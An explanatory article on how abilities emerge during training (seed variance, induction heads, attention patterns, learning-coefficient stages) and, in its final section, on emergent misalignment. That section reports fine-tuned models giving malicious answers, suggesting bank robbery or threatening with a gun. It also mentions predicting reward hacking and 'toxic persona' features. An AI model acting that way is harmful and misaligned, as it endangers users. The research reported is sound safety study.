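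At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one high, and more runs fell in the high cluster as the networks grew. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if it solved more than 20% of the problems. Both the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually with size, except for a sharp step between two and three layers. But the most common score jumped from low to high.

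Highly successful runs first appeared at 3 layers, or at 2 heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width. They take these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. It took a larger model for most runs to succeed. Someone who trained one network per size would probably notice only the size at which success becomes common, and could easily mistake it for the minimum.

In a second task, the networks counted upwards from one number to another, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. Zhao and colleagues trained 250 seeds at each size, drew a curve across sizes for each seed, and scored the curves for linearity and breakthroughness, the two BIG-bench measures. With the same data and settings, seed 93 gave a sudden jump and seed 205 a nearly straight rise. These are the most extreme of the 250 curves, so they don't represent the usual result. A larger network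 also draws different initial weights from the same seed number, so each curve is in effect made up of one random draw per size.

As the counting networks grew wider, their average accuracy also fell over part of the range and then rose again. Among runs that solved more than half of the problems, accuracy improved throughout, and only the share of such runs dipped. Wu and Lo traced U-shaped curves to questions of different difficulty, but a dip in the share of successful runs can also produce one.

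### A smooth average over split runs

Suppose that a successful run always scores 90% and a failed run 0%, and that success becomes more likely at each of four model sizes:

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The same four success rates can produce different curves when a researcher trains one network per size. The scores will be 0, 0, 90, 90 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 34%. The score rises once and never falls in 71% of possible series, including this one. In another 25% it falls at some larger size, and in the remaining 4% it stays flat.

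Individual networks may acquire the ability abruptly even though the mean has no threshold. At the third size, each network scores either 90% or zero, and none scores the mean of 54%. The mean would be the same if every run scored 54%, so distinguishing the two cases requires the individual scores. Even measuring the mean takes many runs. At the third size, an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 14 points, and at the second size, three runs will all fail about a third of the time.

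The jump can therefore be real for a given network even though the scale at which it occurs depends partly on chance. This makes a threshold read off a single curve unreliable. Forecasters would need to predict the probability that a run succeeds as well as the score of a successful run.

Exact-match scoring could produce two clusters by itself. By Schaeffer's formula, a network with a 0.90 chance of getting each digit right would solve 1.5% of 40-digit sums, and one with a 0.99 chance would solve 67%. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the networks with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each correct answer, averaged over the set of test problems $X$:

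$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\ell(x_i)$ is the loss on token $i$ of problem $x$. They used the worst token because an average over all tokens would hide a rare mistake among many easy digits. The addition runs still formed two clusters. The counting runs clustered less clearly because the losses of the failed runs varied widely.

### Clusters in language models

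To avoid training large language models from scratch dozens of times, Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the final attention layer and the output weights with random numbers. They then trained each whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs of the smaller model scored near 0%. At 10%, one group of runs still scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all the runs scored around chance or better, and the larger model already did so at 10%.

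The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of loss on the training text had one smooth, nearly symmetric peak. This suggests that the split is specific to the task rather than a result of general variation in how well training went.

However, the gap between the groups mainly reflects whether a run had relearned the answer format. A model that scores near 0%, well below chance, is failing to give valid answers. Some runs in the upper group also recovered part of the model's knowledge. All 80 runs started with the same pretrained lower layers, so models pretrained separately might differ more, or in other ways.

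Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch on a smaller language task, turning statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but the data also contained statements to copy, whose structure favoured one rule or the other. On test sentences where the two rules give different questions, a network scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the cruder one.

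When 10% of the statements favoured the correct rule, the 80 runs split between scores of 0% and scores of 80% to 100%. When 90% did, networks with three layers clustered around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. The larger networks, with six layers, were more divided. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0%, having learned a different rule that fitted every question in their training data. Here too, averaging over seeds did not smooth out every jump, as the mean rose from near 0% to about 80% when the share of statements favouring the correct rule reached 10%.

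### When an ability appears during training

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list clusters across seeds as one of three signs of a discrete mechanism, along with sharp changes during training and sharp changes as model size increases. Scores alone can't identify the mechanism. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the mechanism in Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten runs of each size. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released these runs in *PolyPythias*, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is shuffled, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

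Baherwani and colleagues tested each ability with one prompt. For copying, the prompt was a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. The other prompts tested whether a model could complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or identify an indirect object by choosing "Mary" over "John" as the person who receives something.

They found the point of emergence as follows:

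1. Check whether the right token is the model's most likely choice at the last checkpoint. If not, the ability never emerged in that run.
2. Test the checkpoint in the middle of the run. If it gets the prompt right, continue with the earlier half, and otherwise with the later half.
3. Repeat until two neighbouring checkpoints remain, one wrong and one right, and take the step halfway between them.

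This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if a model that gets the prompt right never gets it wrong again, which the group says it verified.

All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy, while some of the smaller models never did. When a model learned varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right token also jumped, so the abruptness isn't only a result of looking at the top choice. But after step 1,000 the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so a change spread over hundreds of steps would still look sudden.

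The group then patched attention patterns from one checkpoint into another. Let $S$ be a head's table of attention weights and $V$ the vectors it reads from the earlier tokens. In the last checkpoint before emergence, Baherwani and colleagues replaced $S$ with the table $S'$ from the first checkpoint after it and left everything else alone:

$$SV \;\to\; S'V$$

They patched each head separately, ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, and then patched the top 16 together. They left out heads that only shifted their attention to the first token, which is common in transformers and hard to interpret. Patching the 16 heads recovered most of the jump, and patching smaller groups recovered less. In the copying task, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

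The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do most of the remaining computation once its heads attended to the right tokens. This is good causal evidence, but attending to the right token is most of what these tasks require, since a head that does so in the first string then only has to copy the token. The group also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt it used to show the result, which makes a large effect more likely.

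A single prompt is also a narrow test of an ability. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several copying prompts, the same run often learned them at different times, so the measured point of emergence applies to a particular prompt and not to copying in general. All ten of the largest models passed the main prompt, but the comparison of runs that passed every prompt includes only seven. In those seven, the sets of 16 heads for different prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets, but in one run the overlap was barely above chance. The group says it doesn't know whether the results extend to models above a billion parameters or to less basic abilities.

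### Supplying the right attention pattern

No one knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built tasks for which they did. In the sparse linear map, the input is a row of 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits depends on three of them:

$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ has three ones, which mark the input bits that determine one output bit. If they are bits 2, 5 and 11, with values 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the output bit is 0. For every output bit, a network has to find the right three input bits among 560 possible sets and then do trivial arithmetic.

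A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned this in steps. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped, each time because the network had learned another output bit. At one drop that the group examined, two heads switched from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct bits for one row of $A$. With other seeds, the network learned the rows in a different order and at different times. This resembles Michaud's parity tasks, where networks also learned each skill abruptly, but here the group could see what changed inside the network.

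The group then gave the network the pattern by adding a constant times $A$ to the scores from which the heads compute their attention. When each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, an ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with the added pattern finished learning in under 1,000, and its loss fell smoothly. This shows that finding the pattern was the obstacle in this task, though the group had designed the task to involve little else.

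A second task had a less artificial structure. The network was given rows of coloured cells that changed over time, with each new colour depending on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. It had to infer from the earlier rows which of 256 rules applied. The attention pattern was always the same simple window, but it was much harder to learn with longer rows. The network made no progress in 10,000 steps when rows had 512 cells. When the pattern was supplied, the initial plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

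More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so more heads give more chances to find it. If each head independently had a 5% chance of finding a pattern in a given period, at least one would succeed 34% of the time with eight heads and 81% of the time with 32. Real heads aren't independent, but this shows how the chance of a sudden event can rise smoothly with model size. But size doesn't always help. On the linear map, networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps what a single-layer network could.

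### Stable averages and unstable answers

Van der Wal and colleagues studied the same Pythia runs and concluded, seemingly to the contrary, that training is largely stable. At a given size, the runs had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests throughout training. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both of them 410-million-parameter models with sudden spikes in training loss.

The group also summarised the weights of each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five stages. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the last three changes of stage came around steps 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, and varied by only 800 to 1,600 steps between seeds. The largest models were less regular, and their first three changes varied by more than 20,000 steps even without the two outliers.

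Similar accuracy doesn't require the same answers, however. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of different runs with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two runs agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when many runs probably shared the same wrong default answer, then settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

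Both findings can therefore be true. If a test had 1,000 prompts, and 60% of runs learned to solve each one independently of the others, every run would score close to 60%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, even though 40% of runs would fail any given prompt. If the prompts instead required only ten separate skills, with 100 prompts for each, the standard deviation would rise to 15 points. If they all required a single skill, each run would score either 0% or 100%. Zhao's addition test is close to the single-skill case, since one general method solves every problem, while van der Wal's tests require many different pieces of knowledge. All the Pythia models also performed at chance on several of the harder tests, so their agreement in accuracy there means little.

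Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found the same combination in next-token predictions. They compared five runs of each model size on 4,662 tokens, measuring how much the runs' next-token probabilities differed. Until about step 256, the runs grew more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when they began to use context, they diverged sharply, even though every run's loss kept falling. Larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start. The runs agreed most on frequent words, while on rare words they differed more at the end of training than before it began.

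Some internal parts do appear at similar times across seeds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the number of training steps before induction heads appear varied by only about 2% to 16% across three seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. These heads typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Copying also requires other heads, so a run can develop a previous-token head early and still learn to copy on a particular prompt much later, or never.

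## Snapshots taken during training

Researchers have to examine several checkpoints from a run to see when it develops a previous-token head and when it learns to copy. These checkpoints are the same network at different times, so differences between them can't come from different initial weights, as they can on a graph where each point is a separate finished model. Researchers can also return to the checkpoint before a change, alter one thing and train again. But a single run is only one sample, and its learning rate usually varies during training, which can itself change the shape of a curve plotted over the run.

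### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens at all. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied how transformers learn to continue it with C. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about it. The vector at C now also records that B came just before.
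2. At the second B, a head in a later layer looks for a position whose vector records a preceding B. It finds C and attends to it. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies C, which raises the probability of C as the next token.

The group identified induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together is no help. To measure the wider ability to use earlier text, they defined an in-context learning score, the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th:

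$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use, so the score is negative, and its size shows how much the extra text helps. In models with more than one layer, the size was below 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. At 0.4, the right token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

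The final gap was about the same across many model sizes. A graph of in-context learning in finished models, by this measure, would be a flat line and would not show the jump that each model went through early in training.

Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. Olsson and colleagues also tracked how well the models predicted individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The last token of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, became much easier to predict. The "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This mistake is good evidence that the models had started to use induction, since a general improvement would not make a token harder to predict.

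The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause in-context learning. Models might learn at that point to pass information between layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. The group therefore changed the architecture. Each token has a key, a vector that a head compares with what it is looking for. In the "smeared key" design, the key of token $j$ in head $h$ is a mixture of its own key and that of the token before:

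$$k_j^h \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Training sets $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. The key at C now contains information about B without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models now learned much from context, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models did so earlier in training.

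This is strong evidence that in-context learning can't develop until the two-layer circuit forms. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. The case for large models is weaker, because the group had only about 15 checkpoints of each and no ablations for the largest. A constant score after the jump also doesn't show that the same heads remain responsible for it.

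### Internal structure that comes first

In BERT, a different kind of model, the internal change came before the ability. BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained it with three random seeds. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. At each checkpoint, they used the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on, and counted the correct guesses. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which the model should assign the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

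To date a sudden change in a measure $f$, they looked for the time $t$ at which its curve bends upwards most sharply, comparing the change over the next $\Delta$ steps with the change over the last $\Delta$:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

The loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Grammatical attention rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise later in the drop. The breaks remained when the group used continuous scores.

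Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss for every pair of grammatically linked words:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} \gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ discourages grammatical attention and a negative one encourages it. When $\lambda$ was positive throughout training, neither break clearly occurred, and the model never became good at the harder grammatical distinctions. When $\lambda$ was negative, the model improved faster at first but ended up worse. Discouraging grammatical attention for only the first 3,000 steps made the model better for a time, apparently because it learned a competing strategy sooner.

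The experiment shows that grammatical ability depends on attention between linked words. Whether it depends on specialised heads is less clear, because the penalty discourages every head from connecting those words strongly. The checkpoints were also essential to the finding, because the group found no correlation between grammatical attention and ability across finished models with different seeds.

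*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports internal changes during a stretch of training when performance did not change. The researchers trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other facts. For each person, they tested the model on wordings it had not seen, so that it could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

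The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Its loss then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. (With 200 equally common birthplaces, this would be $\ln 200$, or about 5.3 nats.) Finally, it began to learn who was born where. The plateau lasted almost twice as long with twice as many people.

To see what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model, then trained new models from scratch, each using the attention patterns of a single checkpoint throughout in place of its own. Patterns from later in the plateau led to faster learning, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it in the new model. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. By those steps, the original model was attending to the words that indicate the type of fact,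 such as "is a native of", at the expense of the name.

These results support the group's explanation of the plateau. Until the model attends to the name when it predicts the birthplace, the training signal from a wrong birthplace is spread over irrelevant tokens, so the loss on facts stays flat while the model develops this attention pattern. Once the model began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident, without being trained to, about people who were not in its training data.

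### Gradual parts of a sudden change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) divided the induction circuit into smaller steps. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences containing two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the network had to give. Labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help. For a long time the networks guessed between the two labels shown, with 50% accuracy. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy reached 99.99%.

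All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy to about 98%, and so did removing the other seven together. An ordinary ablation would therefore make the strongest head look almost unimportant, although it can do nearly the whole task alone.

Barez and colleagues cite this as a case in which many heads change gradually while their combined effect changes sharply. But adding up the heads can't explain the sharp change, because when Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each network still had a plateau and a sudden drop, though later.

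Their own explanation is that the circuit's parts multiply. They illustrate it with three vectors that a network has to learn together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\big)^2$$

The stars mark the correct values. When each of the three parts is at 10% of its final strength, their product is at 0.1% of its final value. The product reaches 12.5% when the parts are at 50%, and 73% when they are at 90%. Each part also learns slowly while the other two are weak, as in Saxe's two-layer networks.

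To test this, the group held some activations at the values that a finished circuit would give them, from the start of training, so that the network had to learn only the rest. They call this clamping. In these runs, one second-layer head was active:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | The rest of the circuit | Much the same |
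| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| First layer and matching | Copying the label | Smooth from the start |
| First layer and copying | Matching the characters | Nearly smooth |

This is better evidence than watching checkpoints, because the group changed what the network had to learn and the jump disappeared. The results also explain why the jump came later with more kinds of character or more labels. More kinds of character made matching slower to learn, while more labels delayed copying. "Smooth" describes only how the network learns a part when the others are already in place. In ordinary training, the same part may hardly change for a long time and then change quickly, because it depends on the others.

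Whether induction heads form suddenly or gradually therefore depends on the scale of description. In Olsson's models, the total loss shows a bump, the in-context learning score jumps, and the loss on single tokens can rise or fall. In Singh's, the loss drops suddenly, but each of three smaller computations improves smoothly when the rest are supplied. The time scale also matters. Olsson's window of 2.5 billion tokens would take 5,000 small updates with batches of half a million tokens, but it is only 1% or 2% of a large model's training, so it looks like a step.

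A network can also change at a finer scale while its score stays stable. Barez and colleagues describe algorithms that persist during training while different components take over parts of them. In some small networks, in-context learning disappears again while the training loss is still falling.

### Breakthroughs that the average hides

Researchers who follow induction or grammar have to decide in advance what to measure. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, wanted to find sudden changes without naming a skill first. Their method, POLCA, splits up the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides the change in that example's loss among different directions of movement in the space of weights. The second step matters because one token may require several skills learned at different times, which was Michaud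 and colleagues' explanation for tokens that improve gradually. The method works as follows:

1. At a series of checkpoints, find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, and keep those along which movement lowers the average loss over the whole of training.
2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, multiply the slope of the loss along $b$ by the distance the weights moved along $b$. With a correction for curvature, this gives the share of the loss change that belongs to $b$:

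$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \text{correction}$$

3. For each direction, add up these shares over time and group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers tried this on three-digit addition, with a transformer of 9 million parameters. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. Sorting by position alone would give about the same figure, since roughly half of all such sums carry into the hundreds place. With POLCA, 97% of the tokens in the purest group involved a carry.

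The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it regroups the tokens for each of up to 50 directions and so has more chances to produce a pure group. But one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries, even though the method had no information about carrying.

The evidence that these skills appear suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a group as a hidden breakthrough if its curves bend most sharply, by Chen's formula, after the total loss has levelled off. About 36% of POLCA's groups met this criterion, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. But the formula returns a time for even a smooth curve, so the percentage measures how many groups accelerated late, not how many jumped. Some of the plotted curves do change abruptly.

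They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe by a simple grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the model's predictions improved on nouns that rename the noun before them while getting worse on similar-looking items in lists, and the reverse happened at other times. Opposite changes like these partly cancel in the total loss. The choice of directions is still a weakness because one direction may combine several skills. They consider the best choice an open question. The method also takes a lot of computation for large models.

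Some measures can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition from fragments to real words in a tiny model that writes one character at a time, with no matching change in the loss. But a word is correct only if every letter is, so Schaeffer's argument about exact match may explain part of the transition.

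### The local learning coefficient

Another way to avoid choosing a skill is to examine how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Many changes to a network's weights leave its loss the same, and mathematicians call such a network degenerate. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, measures how degenerate it is. Take weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

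$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

where $c$ and $m$ are further constants. Consider a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$. The weights with loss up to $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight is free to vary and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. A lower coefficient means more freedom to change the weights without harm, and roughly speaking a simpler solution.

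Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they sampled weights near the current ones, favouring those with low loss, and measured how much higher their loss was on average. They then divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing.

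This gave five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. In the second, it learned common longer phrases and began to use the positions of tokens. Previous-token heads appeared in the third stage, and induction heads appeared in the fourth, when the in-context learning score also changed. Runs with other seeds had similar stages. The coefficient thus reflected the formation of the induction circuit, although calculating it doesn't involve attention patterns or repeated text.

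The theory behind the method comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

$$F_n = n\,\ell + \lambda\log n$$

where $\ell$ is its loss. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 30. The simple solution wins up to about 20,000 examples, and then the preference switches to the complex one. A gradual increase in data can therefore cause a sudden change of solution.

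Training by gradient descent differs from the process the theory describes, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as an analogy. They claim in their title that degeneracy "drives" development, but their evidence, which they call preliminary, is that the two change together. They also fixed the stages before looking for changes in structure and behaviour. With enough measures to choose from, an investigator could probably find something that changes in any period.

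A version of the coefficient for single heads gives stronger support, because it led researchers to a previously unknown circuit. Barez and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who tracked this version while training a two-layer transformer. Heads of the same type had similar curves, and the analysis revealed a circuit for common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. So far, researchers have applied this version only to toy models.

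### Detection in hindsight

Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, define a measure of it, and apply the measure to earlier checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did for grokking. Barez and colleagues know of no case in which the local learning coefficient predicted a transition before it happened.

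Researchers who look for warning signs in hindsight can also miss false alarms. Chen and colleagues show that grammatical attention came before grammatical ability in their runs, but someone monitoring a new run would need to know how often such a structure forms without a new ability following. To find out, researchers would have to choose the measure and the warning threshold beforehand and record every alarm.

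Barez and colleagues cite two results that come closer to real forecasts. Biderman and colleagues (2023) proposed ways to forecast from partly trained checkpoints whether a model will memorise a given text. Abahana and colleagues (2026) used measurements from training to predict reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well while its answers get worse. Their predictor had a ROC-AUC of 0.82, which means that 82% of the time it would rank a case that leads to reward hacking above one that doesn't. Neither method predicts when a new ability will suddenly appear.

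Researchers have begun to work out what determines when induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* varied batch size and context length (the amount of text the model sees at once) in training runs of a billion tokens. Induction heads formed in most of these runs, well before the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson's window begins, so the start of that window is not a general threshold. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the text chunks contained a repeated pair of tokens.

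In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a rule for how long an induction head takes to emerge in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights, and found in experiments that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. Within those three, the time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context should make this time about four times as long, but a forecaster would need at least one completed run to convert that ratio into a number of steps.

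## Unplanned behaviours in fine-tuned models and groups of agents

Induction heads help a model predict text, so it makes sense that training produces them. Some fine-tuned models, however, have picked up behaviour that their developers did not intend and their training examples did not show. This untrained-for emergence need not be abrupt.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's group had picked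 for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls that did not produce the effect, one fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code presented as educational material. The answers in the second control were insecure too, so the flaws alone can't explain the change, and the apparent intent behind them seems to matter.

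Training on other kinds of bad examples has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They also got the effect from reinforcement learning, in which the model gets only a score for each answer. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they suspect the model was drawing on something it had already learned.

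Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect much less often in other models. They trained separate versions of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure and secure code, using two random seeds, and had each version complete 240 unfinished sentences. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed a sentence about the speaker being betrayed by ending the friendship after training on secure code, but by threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model scored the completions, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one. Two models met this standard on both seeds, three on one seed and seven on neither.

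The models in both consistent cases had more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests a threshold in model size, but the threshold depends on the training data. When the same researchers trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the test, though the test includes questions about harm and safety. Wang and colleagues also cite Turner and colleagues (2025), who got 40% misaligned answers from a model with only 14 billion parameters.

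### Is the change sudden?

Schreiber and Goldstein followed their models through 40 steps of fine-tuning. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the insecure version scored about the same as the secure one until step 8, by which point it had learned 93% of the coding task, and then its score fell sharply. In the seven runs with an effect, the last checkpoint without a significant difference ranged from step 8 to step 36. This is good evidence that one can often stop training before serious misalignment, but weaker evidence that misalignment begins suddenly, because a small early decline would not have been significant.

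Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp internal transition in a deliberately simple set-up. They froze the model's weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using risky financial advice. They measured how sharply the adapter's path turned at each step $t$:

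$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\; v_{t+5}-v_t\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is one of the adapter's vectors at step $t$. On a straight path the two differences point in opposite directions, so $c_t$ is −1. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and +1 for a complete reversal.

The measure spiked around step 200, but without a matching rise in misaligned answers. When the group then trained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the measure rose and fell in waves whichever way the behaviour was changing. The mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the spike came from the rank-1 adapter and the answers came from a run with a larger adapter. Even so, the measure is a poor marker of misalignment, because the signal did not recur in later phases.

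The same experiment shows that a sudden change is easy to misread. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They also counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A cut-off of this kind can make a gradual decline look like a jump, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for test scores.

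### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for what the different bad datasets had in common. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a small number of active features out of a large dictionary, here 2.1 million. Their search had three stages:

1. Run the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
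2. Steer the original model with each feature, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and see which ones produce misaligned answers.
3. Subtract the same directions in the misaligned models and check that misalignment falls.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that tell a model to play a role without rules. Several others relate to sarcasm. They propose that a model learns many such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters that make those answers likely, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour.

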